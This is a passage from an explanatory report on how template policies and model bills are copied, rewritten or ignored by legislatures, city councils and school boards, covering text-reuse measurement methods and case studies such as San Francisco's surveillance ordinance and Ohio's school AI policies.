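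San Francisco has been rewriting its ordinance ever since. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) called the law a success because city supervisors and the public got a yearly report on new spying technology. But Proposition E, which voters approved in March 2024, lets the police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before the supervisors act, according to a city ordinance. It also exempts police drones and cameras from the surveillance rules, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *Provision in megabill could lead to more surveillance in SF* (2026).

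In July 2026 the supervisors voted 7–4 to have the city audit its use of surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. Mission Local (2026) reported that the change was part of a 362-page ordinance meant to tidy up the city's codes. The city attorney's office prepared the ordinance with a Stanford lab that used AI to find redundancies. Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who voted against it, had relied on Anthropic's Claude to understand what it changed. Before the vote, the supervisors restored some other reports the ordinance would have cut, including those on domestic violence and sexual harassment. If anything, the previous year's audit had supported more oversight. It criticized the exemptions that law enforcement agencies could claim and noted that no city body was responsible for monitoring surveillance technology.

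These edits fit what Carley and colleagues found about amendment, because the pressure came from inside the city. But they loosened the rules, whereas legislatures mostly amended their renewable energy laws to require more. One possible reason is that renewable standards bind utilities, while a surveillance ordinance binds the city's own police, who can lobby the council every year about rules they find burdensome.

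The city may weaken the right to sue next. In September 2025, Supervisor Matt Dorsey introduced a bill that would still let residents bring these suits against the city but would stop those who win from recovering their legal fees. He argued that the fees encourage baseless suits and have already cost taxpayers hundreds of thousands of dollars. The bill was still pending in July 2026.

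## The view that wording spreads without changing conduct

San Francisco's officials keep arguing over their surveillance ordinance because they expect its wording to affect what the police do. On the third view of templates, this is unusual. An institution often adopts a policy because having one brings approval, money or protection from lawsuits, and it can get all of these without following the policy. If that is right, researchers could measure copying and rewriting perfectly by comparing texts and still learn little about what officials do.

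### Why an institution would ignore its own policy

The classic argument comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Theories of bureaucracy assumed that organizations had formal rules because rules coordinate work. But researchers studying real organizations kept finding that staff broke the rules and that managers never carried out many of their decisions. Meyer and Rowan concluded that rules also help an organization look responsible. If it has the policies, departments and job titles that outsiders consider proper, investors, regulators and courts treat it as responsible. A building needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. A company can commission an economic forecast that nobody reads, and if its plan fails, the managers can point to the forecast as proof that they were careful.

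Policies that an organization adopts for this reason often suit its work badly. A general rule cannot fit every case, so a government-required curriculum may be wrong for the students in a particular classroom. Outside bodies may also make conflicting demands. The organization could refuse to adopt the policy, cut itself off from outsiders, admit that the policy does not work, or promise to reform, but it would lose some of the approval it wanted. It is easier to decouple, which means keeping the policy, letting staff do the job as they think best, and avoiding inspections that would expose the gap between policy and practice. Accreditors, boards of trustees and government agencies often go along with this by taking the policy at face value.

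Meyer and Rowan therefore expected organizations in the same field to have similar policies but varied practices. They expected the gap between policy and practice to be widest where results are hard to judge, as in schools, research units and government agencies. The quality of a high school graduate's education, for example, is harder to check than the quality of a car. They illustrated their theory with examples but did not measure how often decoupling happens.

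### When courts accept a policy as proof

Edelman (2016), a sociologist of law, went further in *Working Law*, arguing that if enough organizations adopt the same ceremonial policy, courts may start to treat it as what the law requires. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law is supposed to regulate partly determine its content.

Edelman's main example is employment discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans it in general terms, without listing the steps an employer must take. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, an introduction to two of Edelman's earlier articles, describes how employers first responded in many ways. The responses that succeeded in showing effort, such as grievance procedures, then became standard. When an employee sued, the employer's lawyers offered the procedure as evidence of fair treatment. Judges at first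 only mentioned such procedures, then treated them as relevant, and eventually accepted them as a sign that the employer had not discriminated.

*When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, examined a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures. In 1998 the Supreme Court made such procedures part of a formal defense for employers. The defense applies when a supervisor harassed an employee but did not fire or demote them. The employer can avoid liability by showing both that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures available.

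Templates probably speed this up. A judge who sees the same policy in case after case may come to see it as normal good practice, even if it is common only because many employers copied it. An employer with an unusual procedure that works better could then have to do more to justify it.

The court opinions cannot show whether the procedures worked, because judges may sometimes defer to procedures that do work. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) summarizes Edelman's view that these practices appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to reduce it. The article also raises the question of when they might be effective. Edelman's theory applies best when the law is ambiguous, results are hard to measure, and lawyers or consultants tell organizations what compliance means. Organizations would have much less room for merely symbolic compliance under a clear law with a public measure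 of success.

### Do copied laws achieve less?

If legislators often copy a law just to have one, copied laws should achieve less than laws that states write or adapt themselves. Joshua Jansa and Robert Dorrell Jr. tested this in a *Policy & Politics* study, and Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* covered their work in 2022. They studied three policies that all or nearly all states had adopted: laws against bullying among children, bans on youth vaping, and a model law to encourage people to register as organ donors. For each state, they estimated how much of the law was original and how much came from other states. They compared these estimates with survey data on bullying and vaping from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and with registration data from Donate Life America.

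Jansa reported "about a 12% reduction in success" from copying. The study did not test why, but Jansa suggested that legislators who copy a law skip the negotiations in which they would hear from the people affected, foresee problems and adapt the wording. That would leave the agency in charge with a clumsier law and fewer people committed to making it work.

The result gives the third view only modest support. Jansa also said that a copied policy is better than none and gets a state "most of the way there", which would not be true if the policy were only ceremonial. Poor results could also occur without decoupling, if agencies faithfully enforced a copied law that did not suit the state. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they show whether teenagers vape, not whether shops check their ages. Low staffing may also be a cause. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Jansa,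 Hansen and Gray, 2018) reports that less professional legislatures copy more. A state that pays for few legislative staff may also pay for few inspectors, and then even an original law would tend to do worse there.

### The drafting signs of a weak clause

Whether an institution can ignore a clause may depend on a few words. Here is a stricter version of the invented audit clause: "The technology director shall have an outside auditor review the department's AI systems by June 30 each year. If the director misses this date, the department shall stop using the systems until the auditor has reported." Each row of the table makes one change to this version.

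| Change | The clause afterwards | How the audit can fail to happen |
|---|---|---|
| "May" replaces "shall" | The technology director *may* have an outside auditor review the systems by June 30 each year. | The director decides against it and breaks no rule. |
| No named officer | *The department* shall have an outside auditor review the systems by June 30 each year. | Each manager assumes that another one is arranging it. |
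| No deadline | The technology director shall have an outside auditor review the systems *periodically*. | The director plans to do it next year, every year. |
| No penalty | The second sentence disappears. | The director misses the date and the department keeps using the systems. |

All four versions keep most of the original wording, so software that measures text reuse would rate them as close copies. The gap may also be in the template, in which case even a faithful copy is a weak policy. Lexipol's police manuals, which avoid the word "shall", are an example. Vague safety commitments by AI companies can have any of these gaps.

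A search for single words will miss some weak clauses and flag some strong ones as weak. "May not" is a prohibition, while "shall consider" only requires an official to think about something. Even a plain "shall" can be optional. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court held that police had discretion under a Colorado law that said they "shall arrest" people who violate a restraining order.

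Outsiders who track adoptions may also miss differences in wording. *How Do Regulations and Technology Affect Service Allocation and Market Structure?* (2024) gives an example from state telehealth laws, which set what patients or insurers pay for a remote appointment compared with one in person. Under the American Telemedicine Association's model, a patient's share of the cost "may not exceed" the in-person amount. The National Conference of State Legislatures offered other wording for what insurers pay, such as "at the same rate". A ceiling allows a lower payment than for an in-person appointment, a floor allows a higher one, and a same-rate rule allows neither. The association nevertheless graded all three kinds of law as full parity in its yearly report cards. These grades drove much of the legislative activity, but no state could improve its grade by choosing one of these wordings over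 another. Among states with parity laws for private insurers, 41% used the same phrase without defining it.

### What a weak policy can still do

Meyer and Rowan thought ceremony could influence conduct, because people who publicly commit themselves to a policy often also feel obliged to make things work behind the scenes. They wrote that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent". They took no position on whether decoupling does more harm than good, but thought it might make organizations more effective in the long run.

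A weak policy also gives people something to quote. A parent in Centennial can ask to see the "AI Use Plan" that the district's policy mentions, and if there is no plan, a local reporter can write about that. An employee can cite a policy when refusing an instruction, and a lawyer can read it out in court. Lexipol avoids "shall" and a San Francisco supervisor is trying to limit legal fees, so some institutions clearly worry about this. But both examples concern binding wording, so they are better evidence that strong clauses matter than that weak ones do.

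There is more systematic evidence that legislators care about results. *When the smoke clears* studied state restrictions on youth smoking and found that states were more likely to copy other states that had succeeded in limiting youth smoking. *Failures* looked at pairs of states with the same welfare-to-work policy between 1997 and 2002. If the policy failed to get people into work, shrink the welfare rolls or reduce poverty in one state, the other state became much more likely to abandon it. An interest in legitimacy alone would not explain either finding. Both effects were stronger in states with more professional legislatures, so part-time legislatures, which also copy more, may be more likely to adopt policies ceremonially. These studies show how legislators choose policies, but not whether agencies carry them out.

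Legislatures sometimes tighten a weak policy later, as they did with renewable energy standards. But San Francisco's recent amendments weakened its rules, so a weak rule will not necessarily grow stronger with time. Anti-bullying laws could provide another test. Every state now has one, and the dataset in Temple University's *New Research Captures 18 Years US Anti-Bullying Legislation* (2024) tracks 122 features of these laws as states changed them.

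Edelman's work also suggests that a weak policy can be worse than none. An employee with a good case may lose because the employer had a grievance procedure, even one that rarely helped anyone. The outcome depends largely on whether the judge asks how the procedure worked in practice. *Laurie Edelman Scholarship and Mentorship in Action* includes a warning against inferring compliance from "ineffective symbolic structures". A judge who heeded that warning would give employers a reason to make their procedures work.

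### Where the three views disagree

The three views give different answers to four questions:

| Question | Templates make institutions alike | Adopters rewrite what they receive | Wording spreads without changing conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do adopters copy? | Most of the text, especially if they have few staff | Sometimes a lot, but they edit the parts that matter | Often a lot, because a familiar text wins approval |
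| Which duties survive? | Whichever ones the template contains | The ones that local politics supports | Mainly the ones that are hard to check or easy to ignore |
| Does the text alter conduct? | Often, because training and updates follow it | Yes, which is why people fight over it | Rarely, unless someone inspects |
| Can outside pressure restore sameness? | Yes, through a mandate or a shared source of rules | Partly, because adopters also adapt what others impose on them | Easily in wording, but in practice only with inspection |

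Heavy copying is consistent with both the claim that templates make institutions alike and the claim that wording spreads without changing conduct. To tell which is right, researchers have to compare written policies with what institutions do, as some have tried to do with school wellness policies. The loss of a binding clause is also ambiguous, because local opponents may have defeated it or the adopter may have wanted credit for having a policy without doing the work it required.

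A 2016 article from LSE used plagiarism-detection software to calculate how much of each new state law came from earlier ones. It reports that court rulings on whether a type of law was constitutional affected both how many states adopted it and the wording they used. Judges can therefore influence the text of laws in states that were never part of the case, but the software cannot show whether officials there behaved differently.

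## How much wording do state legislatures copy?

At least 1% of the bills that legislators introduced between 2010 and 2018 were near-verbatim copies of known model bills. Copying looks far more common among laws on subjects that have already spread from state to state. The average new law on those subjects scores 63 out of 100 for similarity to the closest earlier one. Both figures come from software that compares wording, so they don't measure how many of a template's duties a legislature kept.

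### Counting words

The simplest method ignores word order. A program counts how often each word occurs in two texts, which turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector. It then calculates their cosine similarity, where *A* and *B* are the counts of each word in the two texts:

cosine similarity = Σ(*A* × *B*) / (√Σ*A*² × √Σ*B*²)

Two texts that use each word the same number of times score 1, and two texts with no words in common score 0. For example, "The developer shall publish the audit report annually" can be compared with the same sentence using "may" instead of "shall".

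| Version | the | developer | shall | may | publish | audit | report | annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "shall" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With "may" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the numerator, "the" contributes 2 × 2 = 4 and the five other shared words contribute 1 each, for a total of 9. "Shall" and "may" contribute nothing because each occurs in only one version. In the denominator, the squared counts add up to 10 for each sentence, and √10 × √10 = 10. The score is 9/10, or 0.9, even though the second sentence makes publishing optional for the developer.

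Such a change lowers the score less in a longer text. If a passage has 100 different words and a legislator replaces one of them, the score is 0.99. Researchers usually discard very common words first, and without "the" the two sentences score 0.83. If the discard list also includes "shall" and "may", they score a perfect 1. Sentences that use the same words in a different order, such as "The state may sue the developer" and "The developer may sue the state", also score 1.

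The method also misses duties that legislatures keep but reword. "Shall have an outside auditor review" and "must commission an independent annual audit" share only the word "an", so they score 0.17.

### Lining up passages

A fifty-page bill may copy a single section from a model bill, and a word count of the whole bill would barely show it. Local alignment finds the shared passage wherever it appears. The usual version is the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which dates from 1981 and was first used in molecular biology to match genetic sequences.

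Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, illustrate the scoring with two bills on a balanced budget. Alaska's contains the words "is amended by adding new sections to read: article", and North Carolina's contains "is amended by adding a new article to read: article". The program adds 3 points for each matching word and subtracts 2 for a mismatch. Where one text has words that the other lacks, it subtracts 3 for the first word of the gap and less for each further word, since someone who edits a bill often inserts several words at once. These two phrases have eight matches, one single-word gap and one mismatch, so they score 24 − 3 − 2 = 19. The bills then give different article numbers, which subtracts 2 points, and share the title "compact for a balanced budget", which adds 15, for a total of 32.

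To find the best passage, the program fills in a grid with one bill's words down the side and the other's along the top. Each cell holds the best score for a passage ending at that pair of words. The program replaces negative scores with zero, so a new passage can begin anywhere. It then finds the highest-scoring cell and traces the passage back to its start.

Alignment is no better than a word count at detecting that an edit has removed a duty. The audit sentence with "may" scores 19 out of a possible 24 against the original, and in a long passage the difference would again be tiny. But unlike a word count, the alignment program prints the two passages side by side, so a reader can see exactly which words changed.

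The scores alone can mislead even with real bills. Linder and colleagues print part of a New Jersey bill that let taxpayers claim a renewable energy credit in five equal installments. A Georgia bill with nearly the same sentence, but with "four equal installments over four successive taxable years", scored 110. A North Carolina bill that kept the five installments scored slightly lower, at 108, because it had changed other words.

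### Does shared wording mean shared policy?

Linder and colleagues applied this method to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Comparing every pair would have taken too much computing power, so they used a search engine to pick the 500 bills most similar to each one. That produced about 225 million pairs from different states. The median score was 18, equivalent to six matching words in a row. About 1.3 million pairs, or 0.6%, scored above 100.

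Some of that shared text has nothing to do with policy. A New Jersey bill that opens "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly" will match others that open the same way. Linder and colleagues therefore compared each shared passage with 1,000 others chosen at random and lowered its score if its vocabulary was common. For example, if its average cosine similarity to those passages was 0.4, a score of 100 fell to 60.

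They then checked the scores against three outside measures:

- **Subject:** they took 1,000 bills from tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills by topic. Pairs that scored above 100 were very likely to be in the same table.
- **Known influence:** where earlier research had found that one state often followed another, the expected total score for the two states' bills was 46% higher.
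- **Ideology:** the highest scores were concentrated among bills whose sponsors had similar politics, although a typical pair's score had little to do with the sponsors' views.

In the first test, the method also missed most pairs from the same table, because they scored well below 100. On a measure that combines how many matches were right with how many the method found, alignment scored 0.17, cosine similarity 0.15 and random guessing 0.06. A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills propose similar policies, but a low score doesn't reliably show that they differ.

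None of the three tests checked whether the bills imposed the same duties. A bill that requires an audit would belong in the same table as one that only permits it, and legislators with similar politics might sponsor both. Linder and colleagues describe text reuse as a summary measure that cannot separate a bill's subject from its ideological direction or its level of detail.

They also used the scores to compare the parties. Among pairs of bills by Republicans in different states, 0.66% scored above 100, compared with 0.43% for Democrats. They had expected this because they see Republicans as sharing one broad agenda and Democrats as a coalition of groups with separate goals. The difference could also arise because conservative groups have written so many model bills.

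### Which legislatures copy more

The score of 63 comes from *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, in which Jansa and colleagues compared nearly 400 bills that states passed between 1982 and 2014. The bills covered 12 policies, among them school vouchers, "three strikes" sentencing and bans on selling e-cigarettes to minors. For each new law, the researchers calculated its cosine similarity to every earlier state's law on the subject and kept the highest score. Two laws on e-cigarettes will share many words even if neither drafter has seen the other's text, so an average of 63 does not mean that legislators copied 63% of the text. The scores are useful mainly for comparing one law with another.

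This evidence supports the capacity argument. Jansa and colleagues ranked legislatures on an index of professionalism, which combines staff, length of session and pay. Their statistical model predicted that a law in California, the most professional legislature, would score 20.7 points lower than one in New Hampshire, the least professional. With a different index, the gap was 14 points. Staff spending appeared to be the most important component, but that result disappeared when the model used weaker statistical assumptions. Scores were about nine points higher when an outside group had written a model bill. More professional legislatures copied less whether or not a model bill existed.

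Scores also rose as a policy spread, by almost a point for each year after the first state acted and by another 0.4 for each place further down the order of adoption. Jansa and colleagues think this shows that states experiment at first and then settle on common terms. But at least part of the rise could come from having more earlier laws to compare. The thirtieth state has 29 earlier laws to resemble and the second has only one, so the highest score will tend to go up even if states don't copy more.

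A law can score high against another state's law and still differ from it in substance. Oklahoma's "Stand Your Ground" law scored 88 against Florida's, but it extended the legal protection to people who use deadly force at work, which Jansa and colleagues call an extremely important expansion. Indiana's "safe haven" law, which lets a parent leave a newborn with emergency workers, scored 71 against the Texas law, but it changed the wording on the baby's age and added protection for the identity of the person who leaves the child.

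Sometimes legislators copy without checking. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error its sponsors had copied from an ALEC model. In 2015 Indiana passed a religious freedom law that combined provisions from South Carolina and Texas. Together, the provisions gave businesses room to discriminate against gay and transgender people, and the legislature had to amend the law within weeks. A similarity score would have shown where the wording came from, but not the provisions' combined effect.

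The 12 policies all spread successfully, so they are not a fair sample of everything legislatures consider. A follow-up study, *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2020), compared the texts of a wider range of policies, 18 in all, and measured how complex each one was. States rewrote complex policies more than simple ones, and legislatures with more resources rewrote more on average. On complex policies, however, legislatures with few resources rewrote about as much as the others did. Hansen and Jansa had expected the gap to be widest on those policies.

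That limits the capacity argument to the simpler bills, where a legislature risks least by copying. It is less clear what legislatures rewrite in complex ones. A complex law has to refer to the state's own agencies, funds and existing statutes, and even a part-time legislature must change those references or the law won't work. If most of the edits are changes to references, a law could have a low similarity score even though its duties hardly changed.

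### The 2019 count of model bills

Political scientists mostly compared states with one another. Reporters at USA TODAY and the Arizona Republic instead compared bills with the models that interest groups had written. Their method, as the Center for Public Integrity published it, had four steps:

1. They collected nearly a million bills, most of them from 2010 to October 2018, from LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation.
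2. A dozen statehouse reporters built a list of more than 2,100 model bills from interest groups' websites, news coverage and interviews.
3. A program compared a model with a bill only if the two shared a keyword, such as "guns", and a string of at least six words. It first reduced each word to its root, so that "walked" matched "walking".
4. Each remaining pair got a score out of 100, based on the longest shared string and on how many shared strings had at least five or at least ten words.

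The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more. They found at least 10,000, of which more than 2,100 became law. They estimated that another 10,000 or so below the cut-off were probably copies too, so a lower threshold could have doubled the total. They also missed bills copied from models that groups keep private, and bills that took a model's idea but not its words. The Center for Public Integrity searched separately for identical phrases, without relying on a list of models, and found tens of thousands of bills. One came from a car dealers' trade group. According to the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*, it let dealers sell used cars under recall as long as they disclosed the recall somewhere in the paperwork.

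The investigators reported that more than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry, and that industry and conservative groups were even more dominant among the copies that became law. The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, gives the investigation's full breakdown of the bills introduced, and Vakil (2019), in *Industry and conservative special interest groups run wild in Virginia*, gives the full breakdown of those enacted.

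| Type of group that wrote the model | Copies introduced | Copies enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,301 | 1,151 | 27% |
| Conservative | 4,012 | 811 | 20% |
| Liberal | 1,602 | 142 | 9% |

Republicans controlled most state legislatures for most of those years, which probably explains part of the gap between conservative and liberal models. The categories are also rough, because the reporters classified each model by the mission of the group that wrote it, or by the dominant mission if the group had more than one. Only 248 bills fell outside the three categories, yet the same investigation attributed more than 4,300 bills to the Council of State Governments, which is nonpartisan. Either the reporters put many of the council's models in one of the three categories, or the two counts used different rules.

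The count ends in 2018, before legislatures took up most of their AI bills. The Center for Public Integrity put a tracker online so that readers could compare copied bills, but the Center closed in 2025, and its website is now an archive.

### Passing a copy and keeping its text

About 21% of the copied bills became law. That rate is hard to interpret without a comparison to ordinary bills. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin estimated that legislators introduced 10,370 bills based on business groups' models between 1995 and 2013 and enacted 1,573 of them, or 15%. These bills made up 0.8% of all bills introduced and 0.7% of all bills enacted, so they passed about as often as other bills, or slightly less often.

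A pass rate also counts a budget with one borrowed passage the same as a law that copies a model bill from beginning to end. In Wisconsin, some of the laws on the investigation's list were state budgets that contained parts of model bills, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Outside Groups Co-Wrote 47 State Laws*.

A copied bill can fail and still influence policy. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank in Arizona, wrote a model bill on free speech at universities that penalized students for disrupting speakers. The office of Wisconsin's Assembly speaker sent the text to the legislature's lawyers and asked to have it "drafted as stated". The bill failed, so it would be counted as one copy introduced and none enacted, but new university rules in Wisconsin took up its ideas.

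The most successful copied bill in the investigation was another Goldwater model, "Right to Try", which lets terminally ill patients seek drugs that federal regulators have not fully approved. It passed in 41 states and then in Congress. Federal regulators already had a program that gave experimental drugs to about 1,000 such patients a year. Alison Bateman-House, a medical ethicist, had heard of only two people who had used the new laws by 2019. Goldwater also pointed to a Texas doctor whose trial involved 200 patients, and said it knew only of cases reported to it. Even with the higher figure, this fits the view that wording spreads without changing conduct better than it fits the other two views.

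The 21% is the share of copied bills that become law, and the 63 measures how closely the average new law resembles an earlier state's. Neither figure measures how much of a model bill's text survives between introduction and signing. Suppose legislators in 20 states introduce a model bill that includes a right to sue, and four states pass it. If each of the four keeps nine-tenths of the wording but deletes the right to sue, the pass rate is 20% and the similarity is high, but residents of those states can't sue to enforce the law.

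To measure that loss, researchers would need to compare each model bill, duty by duty, with the bill as introduced, the amended versions and the final law. The sample would have to include model bills that no state passed. Language models could do the first reading of thousands of laws. Lawyers would check a sample of the results, because a penalty may be in another part of the state's code and a definition can exempt many of the people a law seems to cover.

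Comparing the four texts would also show when a provision was dropped. If a right to sue is missing from the introduced bill, the sponsor or the drafting office left it out, but if it disappears in committee, someone probably objected to it there.

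## What do school boards keep and change?

School boards are a better test than legislatures of how template policies get edited, because hundreds of boards start from the same few short texts. Five Ohio boards all kept the state's paragraph on data privacy nearly word for word in their AI policies. Two of the five dropped the working group and the regular updates for parents, which would have taken staff time. Studies of school wellness policies, which are older, suggest that the strength of a board's policy depends heavily on which template the board started from.

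### How a policy service works

A board that subscribes to its association's policy service gets access to a manual of model policies. In Washington State the subscription costs $990 a year, according to *Defining “Model Policy”*, a guide from the Washington State School Directors' Association (WSSDA). A model typically comes with a "model procedure" that tells staff how to carry out the policy. A school lawyer works on every model, and specialists such as police chiefs and school nurses help with some.

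The association sorts its models into three categories so that boards know which ones to deal with first. Boards can edit or ignore any model unless the legislature requires it, which is rare. The association's staff will review a district's manual and recommend updates. It also publishes a magazine that explains the reason for each revision, whereas Lexipol gives its police subscribers much less explanation.

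The policies in these manuals are organized by code. The Ohio School Boards Association files its sample AI policy under EDEC, while Neola, a rival service that supplies boards in Ohio and other states, uses 7540.09. Codes let one policy refer to another, so a Neola board's AI policy can cite Policy 8330 for the rules on student records. They also let the service tell subscribers which section to replace. Neola's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* template of September 2024 has a volume and issue number, and boxes that a board can tick to customize the policy without writing any text of its own.

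Other states' school board associations can also subscribe to the Washington service, so wording can spread between states. Similar sharing may explain the stray reference to an "AI Use Plan" in the policy of Centennial, the Minnesota district. The Missouri School Boards' Association (2024) had already published an AI policy that promises parents a yearly summary, including any significant changes to the "AI Use Plan". Minnesota's association may have borrowed from Missouri's, or both may have used an earlier source.

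### What templates did to school wellness policies

In 2004 Congress required every district in the federal school lunch program to adopt a wellness policy on nutrition and physical activity. Districts had to act quickly, and many used a template. Researchers have since scored thousands of clauses in these policies, so the policies are the best evidence on how templates affect the content of school policies.

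The usual scoring tool is the Wellness School Assessment Tool, or WellSAT. Schwartz, Piekarz-Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Wellness School Assessment Tool Version 3.0*, describe its latest overhaul, for which they surveyed 77 experts and checked that different readers gave the same scores on 50 policies. A reader goes through a list of items and gives each one 0 if the policy leaves it out, 1 if the policy mentions it vaguely and 2 if the policy commits the district to something specific. "Students will take physical education" would score 1. A promise of 50 minutes a day, at least 30 of them vigorous or moderately so, would score 2. Two figures follow:

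comprehensiveness = items scoring 1 or 2 / all items

strength = items scoring 2 / all items

A policy that leaves out three of ten items, mentions five vaguely and is specific about two scores 0.7 for comprehensiveness and 0.2 for strength. Researchers usually calculate both scores for each subject, such as nutrition education, and then average each one across subjects.

*School wellness policies* (Smith, Capogrossi and Estabrooks, 2012) used this method in Virginia to compare ten policies based on the state school boards association's template with ten that districts had written themselves. The template-based policies averaged 0.09 for strength and 0.31 for comprehensiveness, while the local ones averaged 0.23 and 0.43. On average, the template-based policies met four of six federal requirements and the local ones met five. Neither group did well, and only 17% of all the policies met every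 requirement.

No template-based policy scored above 0.2 for strength, as one would expect if boards copied a vague text without changing it. One said that strategies for encouraging healthy habits at home "are in place" but didn't name any. The study can't show that the template made the policies worse, however, because seven of the ten districts that used it had fewer than 5,000 students, compared with two of the ten that wrote their own. Without the template, a small district might have written an even weaker policy or none at all.

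Templates also differ in quality. In a study of Michigan schools, the template a district used mainly determined the quality of its wellness policy, Medical Xpress (2014) reported. Nearly all the policies came from templates by states, nonprofits or businesses. The policies included 40% of the federally required items, and only 19% had specific strategies.

The pattern is similar in New Zealand, where *Culture of Healthy Eating and Food Environments, Policies, and Practices* found that 23 of 26 school food policies came from one website, SchoolDocs. The policies averaged 6 out of 10 for comprehensiveness but only 1.38 for strength. The template had two versions, and 13 of the 23 schools had the one without a rule that schools provide only water and plain milk.

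Vague wording matters less if schools do the same things anyway. The evidence is mixed, but it leans toward strong wording having some value. *The Relationship between Written District Policies and School Practices among High-Need Districts* (Boehm, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) compared policies with practices at 295 schools in 70 New York districts. Overall, schools were more likely to follow healthy practices where the written policy was stronger. *District Wellness Policy Nutrition Standards Are Associated with Healthier District Food Procurement* (Piekarz-Porter, Leider and colleagues, 2020) used a national sample of 490 school food authorities. It found that districts with nutrition standards in their wellness policies also tended to have healthier standards for buying food. But this study compared two sets of documents, and a purchasing standard doesn't directly determine what students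 eat. In Michigan, written policies had little relation to what administrators and food service directors said their schools did.

All of these studies compared districts at a single point in time. A district that already has daily physical education can promise it without changing anything, so good practice may lead to strong wording rather than the reverse.

*Local Wellness Policy 5 Years Later* (Belansky, Cutforth and colleagues, 2013) surveyed staff at 45 low-income elementary schools in rural Colorado a year before the federal requirement took effect and again five years after it. Minutes of physical education and recess had not increased, and neither had servings of fresh fruit and vegetables. But the share of schools that forbade teachers to take away recess as a punishment rose from 9.7% to 38.5%, and the share that forbade them to use recess for catching up on classwork rose from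 3.2% to 28.2%. The study had no comparison group, so the federal requirement may not have caused these changes. Still, the rules the schools changed required almost no money or time in the school day, unlike adding physical education, recess or fresh produce.

### TeachAI's template in state guidance

For AI policy, school districts also get guidance from state education departments, which have templates of their own to copy. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, read the guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico, totaling 1,539 pages. They recorded which topics each document covered and traced the documents' references to 328 distinct sources.

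The most cited source was FERPA, the federal student privacy law, which appeared in 29 of the 36 documents. TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative, appeared in 28. Code.org, which advocates for computer science in schools, helped launch the initiative. TeachAI's toolkit includes a guidance template that Wyoming used word for word and that West Virginia and Utah adapted.

Memon and colleagues also used a computer to compare every state's text with TeachAI's. They found 88 nearly identical sentences and 6,239 shared ten-word phrases. The phrases overlap, so a copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them (words 1 to 10, words 2 to 11, and so on). The 6,239 phrases are therefore equivalent to about 70 such passages across all the documents.

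States often cited one another but seldom acknowledged using each other's material. Of 61 citations from one state to another, 53 were footnotes or entries in resource lists. Only eight were explicit adoptions, in which a state acknowledged using specific material from another. Ohio, for example, built on Washington's model for student use of AI, and North Dakota built on North Carolina's plan for introducing it. The count excludes unacknowledged borrowing, so eight is a minimum. Publishing early helped a state get cited but didn't guarantee it. California was the second state to publish, in September 2023, but only four others cite it.

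On average, two states shared about one in eight of the sources that either of them cited, whether or not they were in the same region. Apart from federal law and material from a few connected nonprofits, most states found their own sources, and 219 of the 328 sources appear in only one document.

Memon and colleagues found almost no sign that states had adapted the topics in their guidance to local needs. States with more English learners or more students with disabilities were no more likely to discuss those students, and neither school spending nor party control of the legislature predicted the topics tested. Tribal communities were the exception. The median Native share was 10.3% in the states that mention them, compared with 0.4% in the others.

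I expect a sample of 36 to miss many moderate differences. The states that discuss rural students had more Democratic legislatures, and this difference came closest to the usual threshold for statistical significance but just missed it. These results also don't refute the argument from capacity, because the researchers tested whether spending predicted a document's topics, not whether poorer states copied more text.

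The method also makes the documents look more alike than they are, because it counts a topic as covered whether a state wrote a sentence or a chapter about it. Privacy, academic integrity and biased algorithms each appear in 35 of the 36 documents. Professional development for teachers appears in 92%, but the documents generally don't specify who should run it or what it should cover.

### Ohio's deadline

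State guidance is only advice, but Ohio was one of the first states to require every district to have a policy, according to Axios' *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* (2025). Ohio Revised Code's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025) required the education department to write a model policy by the end of 2025, and districts, charter schools and STEM schools to adopt a policy by July 1, 2026. The law firm KJK (2026) points out that the statute does not specify what a local policy must contain, so a board could comply by adopting the model verbatim or by writing something quite different.

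The department released its model policy on December 30, 2025. Government Technology reported that it had few specifics. Chris Woolard, the department's chief integration officer, expected to "come back and revise this policy" as the technology changed.

The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce had itself copied its definitions from several places. Its definition of AI comes from a federal statute, and its definition of generative AI comes from the state's administrative code. It credits the school boards association's sample policy for its definition of "AI tool". The generative AI definition covers only "internet-based" programs that use large language models. Read literally, it leaves out any model that runs on a school's own computers and any image generator that works without a language model. Four of the five policies compared below include this definition. The omissions probably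 do little harm, because most of the policies' rules apply to "AI" or "AI tools" in general.

### Five Ohio policies, clause by clause

Two of the five policies appear to be local edits: Franklin Local Schools' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Education* and Hilliard City School District's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The other three came through Neola: Southern Local's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Niles City's policy of the same name, and the policy of the Ohio Valley Educational Service Center, a regional body that serves districts. The table shows what happened to eight clauses of the state's model.

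| Clause in the state's model | Franklin Local | Hilliard | Southern Local | Niles City | Ohio Valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
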